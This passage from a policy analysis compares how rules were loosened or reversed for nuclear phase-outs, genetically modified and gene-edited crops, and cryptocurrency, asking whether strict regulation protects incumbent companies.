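Germany's nuclear phase-out began after a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998. The coalition negotiated with the power companies and changed the law in 2002. The law banned new reactors and limited how much electricity each existing one could produce before it had to close. The limits were based on about 32 years of operation.

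Under this allowance, a company could delay a reactor's closure by running it less or by moving allowance to it from another plant. Only two reactors had closed by 2009, when Angela Merkel formed a coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats that was more sympathetic to nuclear power. In 2010 the coalition extended the lives of the remaining 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. It kept the ban on new reactors, so the extension delayed the phase-out without repealing it.

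Chancellor Merkel's reversal of Germany's nuclear phase-out lasted a few months, and she abandoned it without an election in between. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, she ordered the oldest reactors to shut down. In June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close all German reactors by the end of 2022. Eight lost their licences to operate that summer, and the other nine received fixed closing dates, which a company could not postpone by producing less electricity.

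The companies sued. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld most of the law but ruled that the companies were owed compensation for some of their losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, another coalition that included the Greens kept the last three reactors running for three and a half months past the deadline. They closed on 15 April 2023. Many Christian Democrats now regret the phase-out, but the coalition they formed with the Social Democrats in 2025 did not agree to reopen any plant. By then dismantling was under way, so restarting a reactor would have required much more than changing the law.

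Sweden held a referendum on nuclear power in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island accident, and parliament then resolved to close every reactor by 2010. Governments dropped that deadline in 1997 but still closed two reactors at Barsebäck, in 1999 and 2005. In 2010 a centre-right government won a vote, by 174 to 172, to let companies replace old reactors at existing sites. Four more reactors closed between 2015 and 2020, mainly because low electricity prices and a special tax had made them unprofitable. A later government removed the remaining limits on the number and location of reactors, with effect from 2024.

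Belgium's law of 2003 banned new reactors and required each existing one to close after 40 years. Parliament postponed some closures as the dates approached, because it feared a shortage of electricity. Five of the seven reactors closed, but in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the newest two running until 2035. In May 2025, after 22 years, parliament repealed the phase-out by 102 votes to 8. Opponents of the law had been unable to repeal it until the last closures were near.

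### Accidents, energy prices and demand

The two accidents are the clearest causes of tighter rules. After Three Mile Island, the NRC added requirements that it could have imposed earlier, and the German government reversed its nuclear policy within days of Fukushima. But accidents don't explain everything. Germany passed its first phase-out law 16 years after Chernobyl in 1986, once the Greens had entered the national government. Sweden had just loosened its law when Fukushima happened, and kept the looser law. Fukushima had more effect where a strong anti-nuclear movement was ready to use it.

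Energy prices and the fear of shortages explain much of the loosening in Europe, including Germany's short delay and Belgium's decision in 2022. Low prices could also close reactors without a phase-out law, as they did with four in Sweden. None of these disputes was chiefly about whether the rules protected incumbents. The reactors' owners lost the most from the phase-outs and resisted them.

Growing demand for electricity is a major reason for the current push in the United States. Murphy attributes this growth to electric vehicles, data centres and crypto mining. Trump wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. Complaints about licensing began decades before this surge in demand, but for most of that time they led to fairly little change.

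Demand cannot be the whole explanation, because American electricity use had been almost flat for a decade when Congress ordered the new licensing path in 2019. Supporters wanted low-carbon power and an industry that could compete abroad, and they thought existing rules fitted new designs badly. McMurray and Houghtalen (2026), who work for a group that favours faster licensing, argue that most of the current rules have had support across several Congresses and administrations. The lopsided vote for the ADVANCE Act is good evidence of such support for the licensing rules, but weaker evidence of support for dropping ALARA, which the NRC had declined to do as recently as 2021 and proposed only after a president told it to reconsider.

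The charge that the old rules kept out new companies probably had the most influence on the content of the new ones. Part 53, the microreactor proposal and the use of government test data all help companies with new designs. Dropping ALARA is different because the duty applies to existing plants and hospitals as well as new plants. The industry's established companies support that change through their trade association. Yandle's theory suggests they would have defended strict radiation rules if those rules had been protecting them from newcomers. But they may expect little to change at their own plants, or hope to build the new reactors themselves.

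## Genetically modified crops: American and European rules compared

Genetically modified (GM) crops allow a closer comparison than nuclear power. The United States and the EU faced the same products at the same time, often from the same companies, but wrote very different rules. A GM crop is a plant whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Farmers began planting them on a large scale in 1996. Most GM crops survive a weedkiller that would otherwise kill them, produce a protein that kills certain insects, or do both.

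### Old statutes in America, a new law in Europe

The Reagan administration decided that GM crops did not need a new law. Its Coordinated Framework of 1986 divided regulation among agencies that already had relevant powers. As the Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) explains, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) covers risks to other plants, the EPA covers plants that produce their own pesticide, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees food through voluntary consultations with developers. Under the framework, agencies should judge a product by its characteristics and risks, not by how it was made.

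USDA's own rules, which date from 1987, fit that principle badly. They cover a GM organism if any of its genetic material comes from a plant pest. This included many early GM crops, because developers often inserted the new genes using a bacterium that causes plant disease. To escape the rules, a developer must petition USDA and show that its plant poses no plant pest risk. If USDA agrees, it loses its authority over the plant.

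The EU regulates GM crops based on the method used to produce them. A 1990 directive required authorisation before anyone released a GM organism, and several crops were approved under it. But in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block further approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No new GM crop won approval between October 1998 and May 2004. The directive remained in force, but governments stopped granting the approvals it provided for. This non-enforcement was unusual because it made the regime stricter.

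The EU wrote the stricter rules during the halt. The European Food Safety Authority now assesses each product, the Commission proposes a decision, and national governments vote on it. An approval lasts ten years unless the company renews it. Food made from GM crops needs a label even if processing has destroyed the altered genes. Accidental traces of up to 0.9 per cent are exempt.

### Did Monsanto want regulation?

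In late 1986 four executives of Monsanto, then the leader in agricultural biotechnology, visited Vice President George Bush and asked for federal rules on GM food. Monsanto did not yet have a GM product to sell. Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), in *Biotechnology Food*, call the request unusual because the administration was deregulating other industries.

The visit is only limited evidence for the entry-barrier charge. It came before USDA's first rules, but it cannot explain the Coordinated Framework, which the White House had published that June. The executives also had another reason to want regulation, since they expected the public to distrust unregulated food. In the early 1990s, with its products close to market, Monsanto pressed for lighter treatment, and in 1992 the FDA announced that it would regulate most GM foods like any other food. If the company had mainly wanted to keep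 out competitors, it would have had more reason to ask for strict rules then than in 1986.

An episode from the mid-1990s fits the charge better. James Walsh, a Republican congressman, proposed removing one of the EPA's requirements for biotechnology, expecting the industry to be pleased. According to Mother Jones' *Paid Protection* (1997), Monsanto and other large companies wanted to keep EPA regulation, and Monsanto's lobbyists called Walsh's office repeatedly. The magazine reports that EPA regulation gave the companies' products a stamp of approval and squeezed out smaller companies that could not afford the process. Yandle's theory predicts that bootleggers will defend a rule this way, but a company that wanted only the stamp of approval would have made the same calls.

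### What approval costs

Approval costs enough to deter small developers. Kalaitzandonakes, Alston and Bradford (2007) estimated that companies spent about $6 million to $15 million on regulatory compliance for a new insect-resistant or herbicide-tolerant maize. A 2022 survey by the consultancy AgbioInvestor for the industry's trade association put the figure at about $43 million, out of a total development cost of $115 million. These numbers come from large companies that seek approval in many importing countries, so American rules account for only part of the cost.

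High fixed costs keep out minor crops as well as small companies. Suppose approval costs $40 million and the developer can charge farmers $10 an acre. American farmers grow about 90 million acres of maize, so winning a tenth of that market would bring in $90 million a year. They grow only about 300,000 acres of lettuce. Even if every lettuce farmer bought the seed, the developer would earn $3 million a year and need more than 13 years to recover the cost of approval.

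University and government researchers overcame this barrier in the 1990s, when they got a virus-resistant papaya through the American system. It helped to save Hawaii's papaya farms. USDA also introduced a quicker review in 2020. The Congressional Research Service reports that these reviews took about 41 days on average and that small and medium-sized companies made up a substantial share of applicants. This is consistent with the older process having deterred such companies, but a fair test would need their share of applicants under that process.

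### The pesticide makers

The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman argued in *Explaining Europe's Resistance to Agricultural Biotechnology* (2004) that the interests of pesticide companies, as well as consumers' fears, helped explain Europe's resistance to GM crops. European companies such as Bayer, BASF and Syngenta held a large share of the world pesticide market but had fallen behind American companies in biotechnology. A crop that kills insects reduces sales of insecticide, and a crop that tolerates Monsanto's weedkiller glyphosate reduces sales of competing weedkillers. Restrictions on GM crops therefore protected the European companies' main business, and the companies had little reason to spend money opposing the restrictions.

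This plausibly explains why the industry's resistance was weak, but it explains much less about who caused the restrictions. European companies were developing GM crops too. Syngenta owned the maize whose approval ended the halt in 2004, and BASF spent more than a decade seeking approval for a GM potato. Bayer, Europe's best-known pesticide maker, gained a strong interest in selling GM seed when it bought Monsanto in 2018, yet the EU's rules for such seed barely changed. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, Graff and Zilberman identified companies that may have gained from the policy but did not prove that those companies shifted it.

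### A trade ruling, national bans and gene editing

The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003 about the halt in approvals. A WTO panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its decisions and that several EU countries had banned GM crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe or whether the EU may require authorisation. The EU had already resumed approvals by then, so the ruling did not oblige it to change its law.

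European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant Monsanto maize, and most of it is in Spain. In 2015 the EU allowed each government to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. The Commission hoped that governments with a ban at home would stop blocking approvals for everyone else. Seventeen countries and several regions used the new power within months. The reform mainly made bans easier to defend in court, and new approvals for cultivation did not follow.

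Gene-editing tools such as CRISPR let scientists change a plant's own genes at a chosen point without leaving any DNA from another species in the plant. Breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations for decades, and EU law exempts the resulting plants from its GM rules. In July 2018 a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice extended those rules to plants made with the newer methods, without a vote by legislators. A gene-edited plant could therefore need full authorisation even if a breeder could have produced the same change with radiation.

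### The EU regulation of 2026

Farmers and plant breeders wanted the Court's ruling reversed, and in July 2023 the European Commission proposed a separate law for gene-edited plants. National governments could not agree on it for more than two years. They approved a compromise on 21 April 2026, and Parliament adopted the law on 17 June. According to the Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. As of December 2026, the old rules therefore still govern gene-edited plants in the EU, and the Commission has yet to adopt the detailed procedures that companies will need.

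The new law divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. They will be exempt from the GM rules once officials have verified their status, and only the seed will need a label. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a label on the food. The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) states that governments may still ban the cultivation of category 2 plants, and that a plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

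The reform weakens the GM regime only to a limited extent. Ordinary GM crops, which carry genes from unrelated species, stay under the old rules. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform also doesn't relax the rules for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

Hungary objected that some plants would reach the market without a risk assessment and some food without a label, according to a statement published by the Council of the European Union (2026). *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs/NGTs* (2026), from Inf'OGM, a French outlet critical of GM crops, reports other opponents' worry that easier approval will help multinational companies, because they can patent gene-edited plants and smaller breeders may then need their permission to use them. This reverses the usual argument that strict rules protect incumbents.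 Parliament had asked for a ban on such patents but got a duty to declare them, a voluntary code of conduct and studies of their effects.

Critics of strict rules and critics of loose ones can both be right that the rules they oppose favour large companies. An expensive approval process favours companies that can afford it. Weakening the rules removes that advantage but may increase the advantage of companies that own the patents. The only binding remedy in the new law is the duty to declare patents, so small breeders depend heavily on the Commission acting on what its studies find.

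### The American loosening that a court struck down

USDA began trying to replace its 1987 rules in 2004 (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order re Summary Judgment*, 2024) and finished in 2020, during Trump's first term. The new rule exempted many plants that conventional breeding could have produced and let developers decide whether their plants qualified. Consumer advocates complained that most GM plants would now escape oversight. Grain traders also objected, fearing that foreign buyers would reject crops nobody had reviewed.

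President Biden's USDA kept the 2020 rule and defended it in court, so the loosening survived a change of party in the White House. But on 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the rule in a lawsuit that farm and environmental organisations had filed in 2021. Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms* explains that USDA had warned for nearly 15 years that some GM plants could become weeds, then dismissed the concern without sound analysis. The judge also found that the agency had failed to address conflicting evidence about the exemption for plants that conventional breeding could produce.

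The older, stricter rules took effect again immediately, but the judge let at least 99 plants keep the exemptions they had already received. By March 2025, USDA had restarted all of its old procedures.

The second Trump administration wants to loosen the rules again but has made slow progress. It planned to propose exemptions in July 2026 for plants and microbes that the EPA already regulates and for products USDA has previously cleared. It had published nothing by 3 August, according to *USDA's 2026 Unified Agenda Includes Biobased Product and Biotechnology Rulemakings* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). In May, USDA also asked the public whether GM organisms need separate rules at all. In its notice (Federal Register, 2026), USDA argues that decades of reviews have revealed no distinct risks from GM plants, and asks whether the rules burden smaller developers disproportionately.

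WSSA's *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), a comment on the website of the Weed Science Society of America, urges USDA to keep separate rules for GM organisms, rather than move them to its general plant pest rules, until it has a transparent, science-based way of assessing them. Meanwhile, USDA is still using the old system. *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 USDA announced it had received a petition to release a type of GM maize from regulation.

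Two years after the ruling, rules from the 1980s and 1990s remain in force under a government that would like to replace them. The requirement to give good reasons for a change protected these rules more effectively than any political supporter had. USDA had worked on the subject for 16 years before issuing the 2020 rule, and its own earlier warnings became evidence against it.

### Vermont's labelling law

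Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on food made with genetic engineering. Food manufacturers sued, but a court declined to suspend the law, and it took effect on 1 July 2016. Several large companies had already decided to label their products nationwide, because separate packaging for one small state would have cost too much.

The manufacturers did better in Congress, where they argued, much as AI companies later did, that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state laws. On 29 July 2016 President Obama signed a law that ordered USDA to create a national disclosure standard and immediately barred states from enforcing their own. Federal preemption thus ended Vermont's law after four weeks in force, without any change of government.

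The national standard was weaker. USDA's 2018 rules let companies replace the words on the package with a digital link or an offer to send a text message, and exempted food with no detectable altered genetic material. Highly refined sugar and oil could therefore go unlabelled, although the EU requires labels on both. The National Law Review (2026) reports that a federal appeals court ruled against the exemption and the digital and text-message options in October 2025. USDA planned to propose new rules in August 2026.

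Still, the manufacturers did not get the voluntary disclosure they had originally wanted. In 2015 the House passed a bill to block state labelling laws and keep disclosure voluntary, but it failed in the Senate. Vermont's approaching deadline probably helped make the federal scheme mandatory. Vermont's law would be listed as a loss in a count of reversals, yet most American shoppers now have a right to information that no federal law gave them before Vermont passed it.

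### England's law and the change of government in 2024

England loosened its rules before the EU did. In 2023 a Conservative government passed the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act, which exempts gene-edited plants from most GM rules if traditional breeding could have produced the same changes. Unlike the EU's new law, it does not exclude herbicide-tolerant plants from the exemption.

When Labour won the July 2024 election, companies could not yet use the act because it still needed detailed regulations from ministers. The new government could have blocked the reform by not issuing them, but it completed the regulations, which took effect in November 2025.

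The EU may threaten the English law more than Labour did. In May 2025 Britain agreed to negotiate a food trade deal that would require it to follow many EU rules. Northern Ireland already follows many EU rules on goods under a separate agreement, and the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs' *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) treats the EU's new regulation as falling within that agreement's scope.

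### Why the European rules lasted

The simplest explanation is that Europeans dislike GM food. In the EU's 2010 Eurobarometer survey, 61 per cent disagreed that governments should encourage it and 23 per cent agreed. But this dislike was not inevitable. A clearly labelled GM tomato paste sold well at first after British supermarkets introduced it in 1996. Opinion soured as campaigners took up the issue and the crisis over "mad cow" disease damaged trust in food regulators. Public concern has since eased. In the 2019 survey, 27 per cent of those asked to pick their main food worries chose GM ingredients. The two surveys used different questions, so their results are not a measure of how much opinion changed, but the law has outlasted the years of greatest alarm.

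Retailers helped the European rules last. In 1998 and 1999 the large British supermarkets, and soon others in Europe, removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. They could still legally sell approved GM food, but labels made each product an easy target for campaigners. Once the products were off the shelves, no retailer was losing sales because of the rules, and few had a reason to lobby against them. This is a form of policy feedback, in which a rule lasts because the businesses that might have fought it have adapted to it.

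Farmers, as well as shoppers and supermarkets, have influenced the EU's rules. The EU has approved dozens of GM crops for import because its livestock farmers depend on imported soya, most of it GM. Meat and milk from animals that eat it need no label. Farmers had less reason to fight for the right to grow GM crops, because the early ones were mainly maize, soya, cotton and rapeseed, and Europe grows much less soya and cotton than the Americas do. Gene editing could offer more to growers of wheat, potatoes and fruit. Copa and Cogeca, which represent European farmers and their cooperatives, called the 2026 regulation a "landmark decision", according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*. The seed industry's association, Euroseeds (2026), also supported it.

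Even with these groups in favour, the reform barely passed. A change in EU law needs the votes of 55 per cent of member states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. In April 2026, 18 of the 27 states voted yes, and Inf'OGM puts their share of the population at 66.59 per cent. Six voted against, and Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria abstained, which has the same effect as voting no. France, which has about 15 per cent of the population, had recently dropped its long-standing reservations, and without its vote the reform would have failed by a wide margin.

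The voting rules probably best explain why the regime lasted as long as it did, since they let a minority of governments protect a law that many others wanted to change. But the rules could protect the law only if enough governments wanted to keep it. The 2015 opt-out is a useful check on whether governments themselves opposed GM crops, because each could use it on its own. If deadlock in Brussels had been the only obstacle to the crops, few governments would have banned them at home, but most did.

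The 2026 reform also avoided a fight over the crops that Europeans first objected to. Its supporters kept herbicide-tolerant and insect-killing plants out of category 1 and left the rules for ordinary GM crops unchanged, so hesitant governments could vote for gene editing without having to defend the GM maize and soya of the 1990s.

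## Cryptocurrency: what the change of government in 2025 undid

The second Trump administration withdrew one of the main federal policies on cryptocurrency within three days of taking office, whereas USDA has spent years trying to loosen its rules on GM crops. Cryptocurrencies, or crypto, are digital tokens that people can hold and trade without a bank, because a shared network of computers records who owns what. The Biden administration had regulated them through an executive order, staff guidance, lawsuits and a few formal regulations, and in January 2025 a government hostile to all of these took office. New York State and the EU had their own rules, which a president could not repeal.

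### New York's BitLicense

In February 2014 Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange, collapsed after losing about 850,000 bitcoins. New York's Department of Financial Services was already working on rules for such companies and finished them in June 2015. A company that holds or exchanges cryptocurrency for New Yorkers now needs a licence, known as the BitLicense. Licensed companies must hold enough capital, appoint a compliance officer, check their customers' identities, guard against hackers and get approval before offering a materially new product.

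Applications were due that August. Reason, a libertarian magazine, counted 22 companies that applied and ten that stopped serving New Yorkers instead, including Kraken, ShapeShift and Bitfinex. LocalBitcoins, which also left, called the licence "difficult to obtain for anything but large companies". The founder of Poloniex told Bitcoin Magazine that even the $5,000 application fee was too much for a small business, and that paying it in all 50 states would cost $250,000.

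Legal work cost far more than the fee. Kraken's chief executive put the legal cost at about $100,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Execs Snub New York Despite Blockchain Push*. That is 20 per cent of annual revenue for an exchange that takes in $500,000, and 0.2 per cent for one that takes in $50 million.

*Startup exodus from New York highlights BitLicense’s threat to innovation*, by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, blamed the departures on a rule it called ambiguous and discriminatory. Fortune (2015) cautioned against overstating the departures, since most of the best-funded bitcoin companies, including Coinbase and Circle, were staying. This supports the charge that the rule was a barrier to entry, because such a barrier would drive out poor companies and leave rich ones in place. WAMC's *New York State BitLicense Triggers Exodus of Startups* (2015) lists one small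 exchange, Coinsetter, among the companies that stayed, but Coinsetter sold itself to Kraken the following January.

Companies had reasons besides cost to leave. ShapeShift, for example, did not want to collect personal information about its customers. Some of the departures may have spared New Yorkers a loss, because hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoins in August 2016 from Bitfinex, which had also left.

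The slow pace of approval was probably a bigger obstacle than the fee. In May 2018, ShapeShift's chief executive, Erik Voorhees, called the BitLicense "an absolute failure" (Wieczner, 2018). Bloomberg Law reported that six companies had been approved. Companies that had applied by the 2015 deadline could keep operating while they waited, but later entrants could not. In 2020 the department created a conditional licence, which lets a newcomer operate in partnership with an approved company. PayPal was the first company to get one.

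The BitLicense kept some small companies out of New York, at least for a time. There is much less evidence that the companies that stayed wanted this. In 2014, Circle's chief executive warned that the first draft would force his company to block customers in the state.

### Guidance that lasted less than three years

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the federal laws on stocks, bonds and other securities. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, people buy a security when they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden, thought that most crypto tokens met this test and that Congress did not need to write a new law for them. The agency enforced this view mostly by suing companies that had not registered. Companies complained of "regulation by enforcement" and said the existing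 forms and duties did not fit tokens. In 2022 Coinbase asked the SEC to write rules for tokens. The SEC refused, and a week before Trump took office a federal appeals court ordered it to explain its refusal properly.

The SEC's accounting staff also issued guidance, most controversially Staff Accounting Bulletin 121 (SAB 121) in March 2022. A bank that looks after a customer's shares normally leaves them off its own balance sheet because it doesn't own them. Under SAB 121, however, a company that safeguards customers' crypto should record a liability for it, with a matching asset, at market value (Congressional Research Service, *Potential Disapproval of SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 121*, 2024).

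This was expensive for banks. Suppose a bank has assets of $100 billion and must keep capital equal to 8 per cent of them, or $8 billion. If it takes custody of $10 billion of customers' bitcoin and records it on its balance sheet, its assets rise to $110 billion and it needs another $800 million of capital. A crypto exchange would make the same entries but has no such capital requirement. SIFMA (2024) and three other financial trade associations told Biden that the guidance effectively kept banks from offering custody on a large scale, "unlike their non-bank competitors".

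Critics usually argue that barriers to entry protect large companies from smaller competitors. In this case, the companies trying to enter the market included some of the largest banks in the country, and the companies facing less competition were crypto firms, so an exemption for small businesses would not have addressed the complaint.

Ho reports in *Gensler Defends SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin on Crypto* that Gensler defended the document as "just a staff accounting bulletin". But in October 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, found that it counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so Congress could vote to cancel it (decision reprinted in the Congressional Record). Mike Flood, the Republican who sponsored the House resolution to cancel it, complained that the SEC had skipped public comment (Ballotpedia, 2024).

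In May 2024 the House voted 228 to 182 for cancellation and the Senate 60 to 38, although Democrats controlled the Senate. Biden vetoed the resolution on 31 May. His main objection, in *A Message to the House of Representatives on the President's Veto* (Biden, 2024), was that cancellation would "inappropriately constrain" the SEC in dealing with future problems. The House tried to override the veto in July, but the vote was 228 to 184, well short of two thirds (Plural Policy, *HJRES 109*).

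The veto preserved SAB 121 for less than eight months. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletins* dates the bulletin's withdrawal to 23 January 2025, three days after the inauguration. The staff needed no vote or public comment. Their notice in the Federal Register states that such bulletins are not rules of the Commission.

Because of the veto, a future SEC could still bring back SAB 121 as quickly as the current SEC's staff withdrew it. If Congress had cancelled it, the SEC would have needed a new law to reissue it.

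### Lawsuits the SEC dropped

On 27 February 2025 the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, which it had sued in 2023 for operating an unregistered exchange. A judge had allowed most of the case to go ahead. SKrypto's *SEC v. Coinbase. SEC Leaves the Field* quotes the agency's explanation that dismissing the case would help its new task force develop a clear framework for crypto. The SEC added that its decision was not based on the merits of its claims. Stewart, Klein and Liu (2025), in *Recent Dismissals Offer Insights into SEC’s Current Enforcement Strategy*, also attribute the crypto dismissals to policy changes by the agency's new leaders.

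Counts of the dropped cases differ. Insurance Journal's *SEC’s ‘Demolition’ of Crypto Enforcement Met With Cheers as Well as Jeers* (2025) counted at least eight cases that the SEC dismissed or paused within a month, including threatened cases that had never reached court. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Pullback Leaves Crypto Enforcement to State, Private Suits* (2025) put the total at around a dozen by June, after the SEC dropped its suit against Binance, the world's largest exchange. *SEC signals a softer crypto enforcement stance as several cases get dropped*, from the newsletter Crypto Compass Daily, cites an SEC report that names seven dismissed lawsuits.

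Congress had not changed the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The change came from non-enforcement, which shows a weakness in regulating by lawsuit. The SEC's view that most tokens were securities had force only while the agency was willing to argue for it in court.

A case that had already ended in a judgment was harder to undo. In 2024 a judge ordered Ripple, which sold the token XRP, to pay $125 million for illegal sales to institutional investors and banned it from further violations. The following year the SEC and Ripple jointly asked the judge to lift the ban and reduce the payment to $50 million. The judge refused twice. In August 2025 both sides dropped their appeals, leaving the judgment in place.

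The dismissals may be hard to reverse. The SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance "with prejudice", so it can't bring the same claims again. A future SEC could still sue these companies over later conduct, and state governments can sue without the SEC's permission, as Oregon did when it sued Coinbase in April 2025.

### Two tax rules, six months apart

American stockbrokers must report their customers' sales to the tax authorities. In 2021 Congress extended this duty to crypto brokers and left the Treasury to decide who counted as one. The Treasury published its definition in two parts.

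The first regulation, published in July 2024, covers exchanges that hold customers' assets, such as Coinbase. The second, published on 30 December 2024, covered companies that run websites for trading on decentralised exchanges. A decentralised exchange is software that lets people trade directly with one another, so no company holds their tokens. The website companies said they did not have the customer information the rule would require them to report, and industry groups sued before the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

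Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel the second regulation. The House voted 292 to 132 and the Senate 70 to 28, and Trump signed the resolution on 10 April 2025. No company had yet filed a report under the regulation, because reporting would have begun in 2027. Congress's tax analysts expected the cancellation to reduce revenue by about $4 billion over ten years. The first regulation stayed in force because the new Congress could use the Act only against rules from August 2024 or later, and this one was a few weeks too old.

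The second regulation might not have survived even if the Treasury had finished it six months earlier. Timing surely mattered, but 70 votes in the Senate would also have been enough for an ordinary repeal, if its supporters could have found time for one. The two regulations also had different opponents. Large exchanges already kept the records that the first one required, so they had less reason to fight it.

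### The bill that FTX wanted

Gensler's SEC was working with laws from the 1930s partly because Congress had not passed newer ones. One of the more promising attempts was the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which Senators Debbie Stabenow, a Democrat, and John Boozman, a Republican, introduced in August 2022. The bill would have put trading in bitcoin and similar tokens under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a smaller agency that oversees futures markets. Exchanges would have had to register with the CFTC and keep customers' money separate from their own.

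The bill's best-known supporter was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, then one of the largest exchanges in the world. That October a draft leaked, and people who worked on decentralised exchanges read it as a threat. FTX had managers, lawyers and an office, so it could register, but a piece of software had none of these, and a duty to register might amount to a ban. Bankman-Fried added to their worry by suggesting that websites offering access to such software might need licences. Voorhees, who had earlier criticised the BitLicense, debated him in public. Consumer advocates had nearly the opposite complaint, suspecting that the industry preferred the CFTC because it would be more lenient. The same bill was therefore accused both of creating a barrier to entry and of favouring a captured regulator.

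FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The bill's sponsors and the CFTC's chairman argued that the collapse made regulation more urgent. But few members of Congress wanted to be seen passing FTX's bill, and it expired in January 2023 without a committee vote, so its failure did not undo any existing rule.

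Days after the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his public support for regulation had been "just PR". That is stronger evidence of insincerity than anyone has produced against Anthropic, but it does not prove the critics right that he hoped to shut out rivals. He may simply have wanted to look respectable to customers and politicians.

The bill may also have had merit despite who championed it. LedgerX, a derivatives exchange that FTX owned and the CFTC supervised, kept its customers' money separate and stayed solvent while most of the group went bankrupt. The main FTX exchange was based in the Bahamas, so the bill might not have prevented the fraud there, but the duty to keep customers' money separate was sensible.

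### One federal law passed and another stalled

Congress did pass a crypto law in 2025, with the industry's support. The GENIUS Act regulates stablecoins, which are tokens designed to keep a constant value, usually one dollar. An issuer must hold a dollar of cash or other safe assets, such as short-term government debt, for every dollar of stablecoins, and publish the contents of its reserves each month. If an issuer goes bankrupt, holders of its stablecoins have the first claim on those reserves. American Banker's *Senate stablecoin bill passes a key procedural vote* reports that the Senate voted 68 to 30 to end debate on the bill, with 18 Democrats in favor. Trump signed the act on 18 July 2025, and it takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

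The act addresses the entry-barrier charge by letting issuers with no more than $10 billion of stablecoins choose state regulation if the state's rules are similar enough to the federal ones. To restrict very large companies, it also requires any listed company whose main business is not finance, such as a retailer or a social network, to get unanimous approval from a committee of senior officials before issuing a stablecoin.

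The industry's larger goal was the CLARITY Act, which would divide oversight of tokens between the SEC and the CFTC. The House passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134. The Senate Agriculture Committee approved its own version in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reports, and the Senate Banking Committee followed in May by 15 votes to 9. The Banking Committee's *What They Are Saying* (2026) collects praise from industry leaders.

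The companies had good reason to want a statute even though the SEC was now friendly. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) notes that crypto regulation can change depending on who controls the White House. The industry had benefited from the change of government in 2025, but another in 2029 could hurt it. Opponents thought the bill far too lenient and objected to giving the CFTC most of the responsibility. According to Law360's *Dems Block Crypto Bill Over Ethics Concerns*, Democrats also considered its ethics rules too weak. Many wanted stricter limits on the president's family, which has its own crypto businesses.

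On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on taking up the bill, short of the 60 votes needed. CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that four Republicans and all the Democrats opposed it. Davis-Diver (2026), in *The Big Crypto Whiff*, stresses that the bill failed despite the industry's record election spending.

The bill was still stalled in November (EconoTimes, 2026, *Lummis Says CLARITY Act Would Address Crypto Market Abuse After Senate Setback*). Senator Cynthia Lummis, one of its main supporters, was trying to win over Democrats by arguing that it closed a loophole they had complained about (Daodu, 2026, *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over*). If it does not pass by 3 January 2027, its supporters must start again in a Congress that Democrats control. Passage before then is possible but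 unlikely, according to an industry study reported by Bulusu (2026) in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process*.

### Rules outside Washington's control

Meanwhile, the EU had written a single law for most of the industry. The European Parliament approved the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) in April 2023 by 517 votes to 38, five months after FTX collapsed. The stablecoin rules have applied since June 2024 and the rest since the end of that year. The law allows existing companies up to 18 more months to get a licence. The minimum capital requirement is €50,000 to €150,000, depending on the services a company offers.

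A licence from one EU country is valid in all of them. A small company therefore pays the fixed cost of applying once instead of 27 times, which partly answers the complaint that Poloniex made in New York. But companies also have an incentive to apply wherever approval is easiest, and the best-known dispute over MiCA is about lax regulators. In July 2025 the EU's markets authority found that Malta had licensed a company without examining some of its risks thoroughly enough. France, Italy and Austria then called for central supervision of the largest companies, and in December the European Commission proposed to centralise supervision.

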